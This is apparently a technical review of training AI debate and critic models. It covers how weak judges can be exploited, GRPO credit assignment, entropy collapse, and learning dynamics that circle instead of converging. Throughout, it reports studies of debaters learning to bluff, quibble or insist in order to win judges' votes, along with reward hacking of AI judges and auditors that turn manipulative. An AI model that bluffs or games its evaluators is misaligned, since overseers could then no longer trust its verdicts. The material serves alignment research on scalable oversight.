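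Following the critic works in these experiments because the critic is free to agree with the solution, so its opinion is informative. In adversarial training, the critic earns reward only when the solution loses, so it learns to object to everything, and the judge has to rely on the objection's content. One commenter on the follow-up similarly complained that the set-up was a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. The experiments show that some weak judges can use a sincere critique, but they don't test whether those judges would prefer a correct refutation to a bluff the critic has learned through training.

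### People and AI models as judges

People might make better judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. In the main experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. When a single copy argued for one statement, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

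AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude's drop could be due to chance, but the other two changes were statistically significant.

The contrast is less simple than the title suggests. GPT-5.2 and Claude were still far more accurate than people after the debate, and the models had less to gain because they had probably seen many of the facts in training. The human result comes from only about 90 people, and no outside experts checked the statements. The debaters also argued for assigned statements and hadn't been trained to win, so the experiment can't show how people would handle a critic that had learned over thousands of debates what fools them.

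Khan and colleagues found that people outperformed AI judges under every set of rules tested, but the judges couldn't read the story being debated. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. Refuting a bad proof is closer to the second case, since the judge has already read the whole proof and may have accepted it.

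An AI judge that starts with a false belief can be very hard to persuade. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% afterwards, even though one debater always argued for the truth. This was partly role-play, because the prompt asked it to answer from the assigned perspective while staying open to strong reasons. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can also lead to systematic errors.

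People can't judge every debate in a training run. Wells and colleagues, for example, used 512 per step. Human judges are more useful for checking a sample of the AI judge's verdicts, especially those that rejected a refutation.

### Testing the judge before training

A trainer can measure what the judge rewards before training begins. The test uses matched pairs, each with a correct refutation and a confident bluff aimed at the same wrong answer.

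1. Take wrong answers from the starting model, on questions with known solutions, and a correct refutation of each. The critiques marked by hand for the pass@k estimate are a good source.
2. For each refutation, write a bluff of about the same length, in the same tone and format. For 128, it might say that the count is invalid because the solution never defines a typing order.
3. Show the judge each critique separately, using the same prompt and rules as in training, and record the share of votes that the critic wins.
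4. Do the same with no critique at all, and with critiques of correct answers.

Here are invented results for the letters problem, showing the critic's share of the votes.

| Critique | Against 128 (wrong) | Against 704 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% |
| "5, 9, 2 is missing" | 40% | 5% |
| Bluff | 45% | 45% |

This judge can tell when the refutation applies. It gives the argument 40% of the votes against 128, but only 5% against 704, where the argument is false because that solution counts the order. But the bluff earns slightly more than the refutation against 128, so a critic would learn to bluff. The bluff also works equally well against both answers, so the proposer would not learn to prefer 704. If the bluff had won only 30% of the votes against 704, the proposer would still learn to give the right answer, even though the critic was bluffing.

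With eight votes per critique, the comparison needs about 94 pairs to measure the average difference to within five percentage points, accounting only for random variation in the votes. Some bluffs will also be much more persuasive than others, so a few hundred pairs is a more realistic target.

The judge's votes are better evidence of what it rewards than its explanations are. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that AI judges often follow superficial cues without mentioning them. A trainer can look for such cues by rewriting some refutations in the style of a bluff, with bold text and words like "catastrophic", and some bluffs in plain prose. If the votes follow the style, training will reward debaters for style.

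The trainer could also test whether the judge keeps its verdict under pressure, which *Jagged Judges* (2026) treats as a measure of how reliable a judge's verdicts are. After the judge accepts a refutation, the proposer would insist, without any new argument, that the refutation is wrong. If the judge changes its verdict, training with that judge will teach the proposer to insist.

If the bluffs win, the trainer can try a stronger judge, a shorter word limit or a different prompt, or train the judge on pairs like these and test it on new ones. Training the judge first has some precedent. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an AI judge in earlier work believed a lone arguer about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) therefore used a calibrated judge, one whose confidence roughly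 matches how often it is right. That judge answered reading questions more accurately when the debaters had trained to win, and the paper found no such benefit from training a lone arguer to persuade. The follow-up to the pixel game, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, also recommends training the judge on the quantity that the debate is supposed to produce.

A good result before training is provisional, because a trained critic will find better bluffs than a person is likely to write. The trainer can partly address this by sampling 50 false critiques of each answer and testing with the one the judge rates highest. The trainer should also repeat the test during the run with bluffs from the current critic, and pause training if those bluffs start to beat the refutations.

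## Crediting the right turn when the verdict comes last

Even a reliable judge gives only one verdict per debate. Suppose that in a four-turn debate on the letters problem, the proposer answers 128, the critic quibbles about wording, the proposer defends the answer, and the critic finds the "5, 9, 2" refutation only in its final reply. The judge rules for the critic, but the verdict doesn't show which turn won the debate, so a simple learning rule makes both the quibble and the refutation more likely.

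### One win in eight debates

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples a group of responses to one question and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The result is the response's advantage. As in the earlier policy-gradient formula, a positive advantage makes the response more likely.

Suppose the critic scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss in each of eight debates. If it loses all eight, the average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the critic learns nothing. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems on which this keeps happening the "dead zone". If the critic wins one debate, the average is 0.125. Each of its turns in that debate, including the quibble, gets an advantage of 0.875, and each of its turns in the other seven gets −0.125.

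Now suppose that four of the eight debates opened with a quibble and four with a concrete case, and that the winning debate opened with a quibble. The advantages of the quibbles add up to 0.875 − 3 × 0.125 = 0.5, and those of the concrete cases to −0.5. The update favours quibbling, even though it had nothing to do with the win. Over many groups, wins would follow both openings equally often and these errors would cancel out. But a rare refutation may win only once or twice in a whole run, so the errors have little chance to cancel.

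Many versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For *k* wins in eight debates, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives this standard deviation as √(*k*(8 − *k*))/8.

| Wins out of 8 | Advantage of a win | Advantage of a loss | Win, after dividing | Loss, after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
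| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

Dividing gives rare wins more weight, which could help with rare refutations, but it also magnifies trivial differences. In the earlier example, where seven critiques win no votes and a quibble wins one vote in eight, dividing raises the quibble's advantage from 0.11 to 2.65, the same as for a refutation that won all eight votes. The undivided version is probably safer for debate.

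### Groups in which every critique loses

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models trained on problems with known answers did worse when they failed every attempt on a larger share of the problems, with a correlation of −0.86. Some of this correlation is inevitable, since weaker models fail more often.

A common response is to discard such groups. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) samples extra questions and drops those on which every response scores the same, and *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several other methods that resample or skip them. This saves computation, but the debate trainer stops working on the questions where the refutation is missing. A simple precaution would be to keep a list of those questions and retry them later with an improved critic.

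*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes giving every success +1 and every failure −1, whatever the rest of the group did. When all eight responses in a group fail, training then makes those eight less likely and all other responses more likely. The paper proves that this raises the chance of at least one success in eight. But most of the other responses are also bad critiques, so training pushes only weakly toward any particular refutation.

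When the critic loses all eight debates, it may have missed the refutation, or the proposer may be right. Training on known answers avoids this ambiguity. If the solution is correct, penalising all eight critiques discourages everything the critic tried, including honest concessions.

### Separate averages for the two roles

Suppose the proposer's reward averages 0.9 and the critic's 0.1. If the trainer pools both roles, the average is 0.5, so a critique that wins 0.3 of the votes gets an advantage of −0.2, even though 0.3 is three times the critic's usual share. If the trainer compares it only with other critiques, its advantage is +0.2.

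In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple poker game and a negotiation game. They kept a running average reward for each role in each game. Without these separate averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the score rose to 47%.

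*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why pooling causes trouble in teams of cooperating models. The average squared advantage for a role equals the variance of that role's rewards plus the squared gap between its average reward and the pooled average. If rewards in the example above have a standard deviation of 0.1 within each role, the variance is 0.01 and the squared gap is 0.16, so about 94% of the total reflects which role the model was playing rather than how good the response was. Calculating averages and standard deviations separately for each role improved results over ordinary GRPO by 5.6% on mathematics and 15.2% on search tasks.

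Keeping separate averages adds almost no overhead, so there is little reason to train debaters without them. But neither experiment used a judge, and the averages don't separate a critic's first turn from its last. *MARSHAL* (2025) also gives players a reward for each turn, which the rules of a game can supply but a judge who reads only the finished debate cannot.

A judge could instead score the debate after every turn. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) does something similar for AI agents that have no answer checker, scoring each turn separately and passing the final result back to earlier turns at a discount. In debate, the discount would undervalue an early question that sets up a later refutation, and scoring every turn would favour moves that look good immediately.

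### Fixing the opening and branching once

Kenton and colleagues use a method they call "prefix-then-diverge" to compare several critiques of a single solution. It also works for longer debates. For each question, their program picks one turn at random, fixes a single version of everything before it, and samples several versions of that turn. It then continues each version to a verdict, sampling every later turn once, and only the chosen turn contributes to the update.

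If the chosen turn is the critic's final reply, every debate in the group contains the same opening quibble, so the quibble gets no credit when "5, 9, 2" wins. The method also compares critiques only with critiques, so it needs no separate averages. Some noise remains when the chosen turn comes early, because a lucky reply may follow a weak critique.

The main drawback is that each turn gets only a share of the training, and that share shrinks as debates get longer. Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and debate took longer to reach its peak accuracy than training without a critic.

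Fixing the opening can also narrow the search. Suppose a refutation works only after an unusual first critique, perhaps one that makes the proposer commit to when letter 9 arrives, and the model writes that critique 2% of the time. Of the 200 visits to a question assumed earlier, about 50 would branch at the final reply of a four-turn debate. There is a 36% chance that none of those 50 openings contains the critique, in which case training would never compare replies that follow it. If the trainer instead sampled 12,800 complete debates separately, about 256 would contain it. A trainer could use more openings with fewer replies to each, but the comparisons would be noisier.

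### Averaging the judge's votes

Kenton and colleagues average eight votes to reduce noise in the verdict itself, which branching does not address. For a critique that wins half the time, the standard deviation of the reward falls from 0.5 with one vote to 0.18 with eight. A group of eight debates then needs 64 calls to the judge, which is practical when the judge is a small model.

Extra votes also make it rarer for every critique in a group to get the same reward. If each critique has a 2% chance of winning any given vote, all eight critiques in a group lose 85% of the time with one vote per debate. With eight votes per debate, the group gets no votes only 27% of the time. However, if the critiques are all equally weak, the differences in their rewards are just luck, and dividing by the standard deviation would magnify them.

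More votes can't correct an error that the judge makes consistently, and they lead the debaters to exploit it faster. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a proposer without a critic, showed the judge two solutions at a time, and gave the whole reward to the one it preferred. The proposer learned to satisfy the judge's preferences more efficiently, but hacking began sooner because the judge often preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

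### Choosing between two speeches

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues branched each debate by having the model write two versions of every speech for one debater. Each debater gave two speeches, so this produced four complete debates and three pairs of speeches to compare: one pair of opening speeches and a pair of second speeches after each opening.

Suppose two debates follow each of two openings. The judge's confidence in the debater is 0.8 and 0.6 in the debates after the first opening, and 0.5 and 0.3 in those after the second, so the openings score 0.7 and 0.4 on average. Arnesen and colleagues converted the gap of 0.3 into a target with the formula 1/(1 + *e*^(−7 × gap)), which gives 0.89. They then trained the model toward an 89% preference for the first opening, using a variant of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of responses. Models trained using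 the judge's confidence won more debates than one trained using only which speech had scored higher.

The number of debates doubles with each additional speech, so four speeches per debater would require 16 debates. Arnesen and colleagues also collected the pairs in two large batches, so the debaters learned from debates with older versions of themselves. And any difference in scores within a pair favours one speech over the other, even if both missed the refutation.

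After this training, the debater beat its earlier version in 82.5% of debates, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. But the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither debater could answer the other. The training seems to have taught debaters to present better evidence, but there is little sign that it taught them to refute opposing arguments.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, too, most of the benefit came from the critic's opening stance, and rebuttals neither improved nor worsened the verdict. A trainer should therefore probably start with a single critique and no replies, so that each side speaks only once and there is no credit to divide between its turns. Every sentence of the critique still receives credit, which is another reason to keep it short.

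### Rewarding what the critic adds

A critic who repeats the obvious shouldn't get as much credit as one who corrects a mistake. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, built this idea into the advantage. Three copies of a small model answer a mathematics question, then three critics read those answers and write their own. The models cooperate, and a program checks the answers. Apart from a small term for length, a critic's advantage is

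2 × (1 if the critic is right, otherwise 0, minus the share of the first answers that were right)

If one of the three first answers was right, a correct critic gets 1.33 and a wrong one gets −0.67. If all three were right, a critic that agrees with them gets 0.

This method gives a training signal in some groups where GRPO gives none. When one first answer is right and every sampled critique ends in a wrong answer, GRPO gives each critique an advantage of 0, while this method gives it −0.67. If the first answers are all wrong too, the advantage is again zero apart from the effect of length, and the missing correction matters most on those questions. The method also subtracts the same number from the score of every critique of the same answers, so it doesn't change which critique scores best.

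The evidence for a benefit is weak. The critics corrected the first answers on 19.6% of questions, while the next-best model, which had no such training, corrected them on 19.3% in the same role. Replacing the special advantage with the ordinary one lowered average accuracy from 41.9% to 41.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The formula needs known answers. In a judged debate, a trainer could instead subtract the verdict the judge gives after seeing only the solution. That would take extra judge calls, and a bluff that changed the verdict would earn as much credit as a refutation.

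### Helpful critics that can't tell right from wrong

The final verdict is an indirect reward for a critic because it depends on what someone else does with the critique. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang et al., ICLR 2026) studied indirect rewards in a setting without a judge. A fixed model answered a question, the critic commented, and the model revised its answer. The critic's reward depended on whether the revision was correct.

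They tried three versions on school mathematics problems. One rewarded a correct revision and another rewarded the improvement over the first answer. Both made the critic too cautious, so the model spoiled fewer correct answers but didn't fix many wrong ones. The third gave most of its reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one. This made the critic aggressive, so the model fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones. In every version, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at the other.

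Xi and colleagues therefore first trained the critic directly to judge whether answers were correct. They then rewarded it for successful revisions, while keeping a smaller reward for correct assessments and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic. On the MATH problems, a three-billion-parameter critic trained this way assessed 82.8% of answers correctly, compared with 69.3% for the best critic trained only on indirect rewards. The accuracy of the revised answers rose less, from 46.1% to 48.6%.

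Both stages used known answers, but a debate trainer could adapt the first stage by teaching the critic to assess solutions on practice questions before debate begins. The skill might not last, because an adversarial critic earns reward only by opposing the solution. Or the skill could survive in the critic's private reasoning and help it find real errors, even after the critic stops admitting that a solution is correct. Nobody seems to have tested this.

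### Scoring every step of the argument

In prover-estimator debate, the critic assigns a probability to each of the proposer's supporting claims, so its individual judgments matter. The proposer then picks the claim whose probability it rates as most mistaken and splits that claim into smaller ones. This repeats until a claim is simple enough to check.

Guan and Hou made credit assignment unusually easy for the critic. Stronger language models labelled the smaller claims true or false, and the critic's penalty was the squared error of each probability it gave. Only the proposer, trained with GRPO, had to learn from the result of a whole debate.

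The models still learned almost nothing. In the one-billion-parameter runs, the critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, the proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and the proposer's policy hardly changed from the starting model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters did not improve steadily either, and their proposers' rewards stayed near zero. The largest model took four days to run 120 iterations. In a printed debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the critic gave probabilities close to 0.5.

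The limitations Guan and Hou list make it hard to accept their claim that these failures are "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". They used small models because of their hardware, kept the debates shallow, and gave the proposer no direct training in how to split a claim. They also describe the labels as noisy. Any of these could have prevented learning even if the game itself were sound.

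The unchanged policy is particularly hard to reconcile with their explanation. They report that the debaters settled into bad strategies, but also write that a frozen proposer would probably have behaved about the same. A proposer that has barely changed hasn't converged to anything. It received at most 20 updates in 100 iterations, under a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and had only three debates per question to learn from. If a good way of splitting a claim comes up in 5% of debates, 86% of these groups of three won't contain it.

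We can blame the protocol only after showing that the same proposer can learn from clean rewards, and then that it can learn ordinary debate on the same budget. Guan and Hou describe an ordinary-debate baseline but report results only for prover-estimator debate, with and without learning. They sensibly suggest checking the labels first, then training the critic alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training both sides together.

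## Keeping arguments varied during training

Rewarding one kind of critique makes the others less likely, so a critic that keeps winning with one argument may stop producing arguments it will need later.

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability across its options. It is the negative sum of each option's probability times the natural logarithm of that probability. Ten equally likely kinds of critique have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If training raises one kind to 91% and cuts the other nine from 10% to 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.50 nats. The chance that a group of eight critiques includes a particular one of those nine kinds then drops from 57% to 8%.

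Training should narrow a critic's range of arguments somewhat, since the critic should give up arguments that lose. But it also narrows the choice between equally good arguments. Suppose two refutations both win every vote, the average reward is 0.5, and the critic writes the first 20% of the time and the second 2%. By the earlier formula, the push on the first is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the push on the second is 0.01, so the gap between them widens even though the first is no better.

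Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive a general rule for this:

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log π(*a*), π(*a*) × *A*(*a*))

Here η is the learning rate, *A*(*a*) is the advantage of response *a*, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Entropy therefore falls when the responses that beat the average are mostly ones the model already favours, and rises when they are mostly rare ones. In the example with ten kinds of critique, moving one percentage point of probability from the dominant kind to a rare one raises entropy from 0.50 to 0.54. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling.

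### Does accuracy depend on entropy?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models on mathematics and programming without doing anything to preserve entropy. They tracked the average entropy of each token, which measures how unsure the model is about what to write next. In runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. Researchers call such a fall to near zero entropy collapse. The two quantities fitted a simple curve:

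*R* = −*a* × *e*^*H* + *b*

*R* is accuracy, *H* is entropy, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and dataset. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of *b* − *a*. A curve fitted to only the first 36 steps predicted the accuracy of one family of models over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

Cui and colleagues concluded that a model gains accuracy by using up entropy and stops improving when none is left. They added that this relationship may not be universal, because other teams had seen different patterns with other models and data. It also applied only to runs in which they did not adjust entropy. When they deliberately raised it, they found no relationship between its level and accuracy.

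Later work supports the mechanism much better than the conclusion. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two models with six learning rules. The covariance formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between saved versions of the models. But the rules that kept the most entropy were not the most accurate. One rule drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the seven-billion-parameter model trained with it improved from 36.0% to 71.0% on the MATH problems. That model fell behind the starting model only with repeated attempts, solving 89.6% of the problems within 64 attempts, compared with 94.8% for the starting model. Yu and colleagues ran each rule only once per model, so small differences between rules mean little.

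In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off more directly by adding an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still kept rising, and ended higher than in a run without the bonus. Across benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.89 on programming to 0.63 on instruction following.

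A debate trainer should read the critiques when token entropy collapses. High entropy is only weak evidence that the arguments are varied, because the critic may just be rephrasing the same complaint.

### Different arguments and different wordings

Suppose a critic has ten equally likely ways of saying that the 128 solution never defines a typing order. Its critiques have an entropy of 2.30 nats, all from wording. A second critic makes two different objections equally often, each always in the same words. Its entropy is only 0.69 nats, but it has twice as many arguments.

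The total entropy of a critic's responses equals the entropy of its arguments plus the average entropy of the wording within each argument. Yu and colleagues use the same decomposition for correct solutions to mathematics problems. The total can rise while the critic makes fewer distinct arguments, if its wording becomes varied enough. Variety in arguments and variety in wording can also change in opposite directions. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a new training method made correct solutions more varied in meaning but slightly less varied in their pairs of adjacent words.

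To measure variety of argument, a trainer can group critiques by the flaw they allege. "5, 9, 2 is missing" and "7, 9, 3 is missing" belong in the same group because both depend on letter 9 arriving during the afternoon. A complaint about the empty pile belongs in another group. Someone then has to mark which groups are correct refutations, since a critic could score well on variety by raising ten different false objections.

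Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, show how to do the grouping on a large scale. They trained AI auditors, models that question another model to uncover a hidden behaviour planted in its instructions, and then sorted 81,000 transcripts by strategy:

1. A small model summarised the auditor's strategy in each transcript in one paragraph.
2. The researchers converted the summaries into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and grouped nearby summaries into clusters.
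3. They named each cluster by contrasting it with others.
4. They merged the clusters into 14 types of strategy, and those into five broad categories.

The auditor's strategies shifted during training in ways that depended on the reward. In the best run, a judge compared pairs of investigations, and the auditor converged on controlled experiments, in which it varied the scenario and treated each reply as data. An auditor with a simple pass/fail reward became aggressive and manipulative. Another, rewarded for how concerning its findings looked, ended up pressing its targets for confessions or failing outright. Auditors trained against several families of target models kept a wider mix of strategies.

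Narrowing can be an improvement. In the best run, the auditor, a small model, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. However, the targets in that run were not learning to evade the auditor, whereas in debate training the proposer adapts to whatever the critic does most often.

For debate, the summary should identify the step that a critique attacks and what it says is wrong there. The summaries should be grouped twice. Groups within one question show whether the critic still produces a particular refutation, and groups across questions show whether it still has general habits such as building a counterexample. A critic could look narrow on each question and still have many habits, because training can teach a model to use different methods on different problems, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues found for arithmetic. A person should also check some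 of the groups by hand, in case the grouping model has put a sound refutation together with a similar but unsound one.

The trainer can then sample the same number of critiques from each saved version of the critic, count the distinct correct refutations, and measure what share of the starting model's correct refutations still appear. Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *EliteReplay*, measured both the number and the share of correct strategies for a model that answers questions by writing database queries. With 128 attempts per question, GRPO and three alternatives kept only 34% to 39% of the starting model's correct strategies. Pass@k can hide this loss. Two of the methods they compared each solved about 74% of questions within 128 attempts, but one found 9.1 distinct correct strategies per question and the other 6.2.

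The narrowing can be nearly complete. *DyJR* (2026) taught a model five ways of writing such queries before reinforcement learning. After GRPO, the model used only one of the five across 32 attempts on 95% of questions.

Some of the apparent loss will be due to chance. An argument that the model makes in 1 of every 128 critiques on average has only a 63% chance of appearing in a batch of 128, even if training has changed nothing. Sampling two batches from the starting model would show how many arguments disappear between batches by chance.

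### Entropy bonuses and looser clipping

The simplest remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective, but its size is hard to get right. Cui and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.001 did little and 0.01 made entropy explode, while 0.005 held it steady without improving accuracy over other methods. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that 0.005 gave better test results than 0.001, so the benefit probably depends on the model and the rest of the training recipe. Sampling more randomly during training only delays entropy collapse, according to *STARE* (2026).

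*The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more basic problem with the bonus. Possible wrong responses far outnumber correct ones, so rewarding variety in general mostly spreads probability over errors. A critic could earn the bonus by wording its quibbles more erratically. Fu and colleagues therefore count entropy only over correct responses, and their trained models found more distinct strategies on mathematics problems than models trained with ordinary GRPO. They used an answer checker to identify correct responses. If a debate trainer used the judge's votes instead, the bonus would also encourage varied bluffs that fool the judge.

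Another option is to loosen a limit in PPO and GRPO. Within one batch, both algorithms stop raising a token's probability once it has grown by a set fraction, usually 20%. A token at 50% can therefore rise to about 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%. Raising the upper limit to 28% gives rare tokens more room to grow and needs no extra computation. Cui and colleagues saw early gains from this change, followed by instability and falling accuracy. The change also helps every rare token in a winning critique, including unusual adjectives as well as words that introduce a counterexample.

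Cui and colleagues' own method, Clip-Cov, is more selective. It leaves about two tokens in 10,000 out of each update, picked at random from those with very high covariance. A related method, KL-Cov, keeps the highest-covariance tokens in the update but penalises large changes to their probabilities. On a 32-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov raised average accuracy from 45.8% to 50.3%, and KL-Cov raised it to 52.2%.

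Jin and colleagues compared these remedies on a single seven-billion-parameter model. The accuracy figures are averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Token entropy | Accuracy on one attempt | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0.02 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Entropy bonus that switches on when needed | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
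| Upper limit raised to 28% | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% |

Entropy varies thirtyfold across the methods, while accuracy on one attempt varies by less than two percentage points. All the remedies solved somewhat more problems within 64 attempts, though the method with the most entropy did not solve the most. For a trainer worried about rare refutations, the results within 64 attempts are more relevant than accuracy on one attempt.

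Clip-Cov's record elsewhere is mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training an AI agent, credits it with keeping entropy in a steady band after earlier fixes failed. In one run with Clip-Cov by Yu and colleagues, accuracy on the MATH problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as responses grew until they hit the length limit. Nearly every attempt then failed, so there were no differences in reward to learn from. Clip-Cov may not have caused the failure, but it did not help the model recover.

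### Penalties for leaving the starting model

A trainer can also penalise the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. This preserves whatever the starting model does often, including its quibbles, and can prevent a rare refutation from becoming more common.

In the simplified model with a fixed list of critiques, the best policy under the standard form of this penalty gives each critique a probability proportional to its starting probability times *e*^(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a refutation starts at one critique in 100,000 and earns a reward of 1, while every other critique earns 0.4. With β at 0.1, the refutation ends up as only 0.4% of critiques, however long training lasts. With β at 0.05, it reaches 62%. A trainer who picks β to keep the critic varied could therefore keep the refutation rare, even though the variety was meant to protect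 it.

In Cui and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty kept entropy stable but reduced accuracy. One method that Moussa and colleagues tested applied a penalty only on questions the starting model already solved reliably, but it did not prevent the loss of strategies.

### Rewards for distinct arguments

The most direct way to encourage the right kind of variety is to reward the critic for arguments that differ from others in the same group. Moussa and colleagues tested a method of this type, SetPO, which gives each response a bonus for how much it adds to the group's variety of meaning. But the trained model lost most of the starting model's strategies and solved fewer questions within 128 attempts than the starting model did. By contrast, a method that kept training on a stored collection of varied correct solutions retained 62% of the strategies.

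In debate, a bonus for distinctness has the most influence when no critique is winning, because the judge's votes then barely differ between critiques. Eight critiques that each invent a different flaw would receive a larger bonus than eight versions of one quibble, though none of them would refute the answer. When all eight critiques contain the same correct refutation, the bonus pushes some of them towards a worse argument. A trainer could avoid both problems on practice questions by rewarding only distinct refutations already known to be correct.

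### What has been measured on debaters

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that solve problems alone. Kenton and colleagues report accuracy, rewards and how well the judge's verdicts match the truth, but not how many different flaws their critic alleged. But their critics and those of Wells and colleagues drifted towards a few habits, such as quibbling and blanket condemnation, so some narrowing seems likely.

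The closest two-player evidence comes from *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The attacker tended to settle on a few methods, and techniques for preserving token entropy did not fix this. If critics behave the same way, the table's gains may not carry over to debate. Counting the distinct refutations that each saved version of a critic produces would take little compute compared with the training run, and would show whether any remedy is needed before a trainer accepts its side effects.

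## Learning rules that circle instead of converging

A critic can keep a wide range of arguments and still never settle on how to use them, because the best argument depends on the proposer's current strategy. When the proposer changes strategy, the critic adapts, and training then rewards the proposer for changing again. Each side can keep improving against the other's current strategy without either getting closer to an equilibrium.

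### Two lies and one check

Suppose a question is too hard for the proposer, so it has to bluff. It can hide its error in a counting step or in some algebra. The critic can properly check only one of these, and it wins if it checks the one with the error. If the proposer hides the error in the counting step with probability *p* and the critic checks that step with probability *q*, the critic wins with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The only equilibrium is *p* = *q* = 1/2.

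The proposer's gradient is 1 − 2*q*, so the proposer moves away from whichever error the critic checks more often. The critic's gradient is 2*p* − 1, so the critic moves toward whichever error the proposer makes more often. Here is what happens when both take steps of size 0.1 at the same time.

| Step | Proposer miscounts | Critic checks the counting | Distance from the even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
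| 0 | 60% | 50% | 0.100 |
| 8 | 50% | 62% | 0.117 |
| 16 | 36% | 50% | 0.137 |
| 24 | 50% | 34% | 0.160 |
| 32 | 69% | 51% | 0.187 |

Each step runs at right angles to the line to the even mixture, so it carries the players around the equilibrium and slightly outward. Their distance from it grows by about 2% per step, or 87% per lap. At step 86 the critic stops checking the counting. Steps of 0.01 cut the growth to about 6% per lap.

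The rewards show almost none of this. The critic wins between 47% and 53% of debates throughout the first lap.

### Recurrence, drift and averages

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that such circling is typical of a large family of learning rules called "follow the regularised leader". These rules add up what each strategy would have earned so far and favour those with the highest totals, with a penalty that usually discourages putting all the probability on one strategy. The best-known member, multiplicative weights, applies the softmax to the totals.

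The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games with infinitely small learning steps. If the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their strategies, almost every path repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point. The proof shows that a certain measure of distance from the equilibrium stays constant, so the players can't approach it. It also shows that the learning rule preserves volume in the space of accumulated payoff differences, so a cluster of starting points can't shrink to a single point.

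The learners gradually drop strategies that no equilibrium uses, but they may keep circling among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues guarantee convergence to a point only when the game has a single equilibrium in which each player always makes the same choice.

Real training takes finite steps, which makes the problem worse. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that with such steps, multiplicative weights moves away from an equilibrium that uses every strategy and toward the boundary, where some strategies have almost no probability. The result also holds for other penalties and even for some shrinking step sizes. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds the same drift when the updates are random. In debate, a critic near the boundary hardly ever samples some of its arguments, so it could easily lose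 them.

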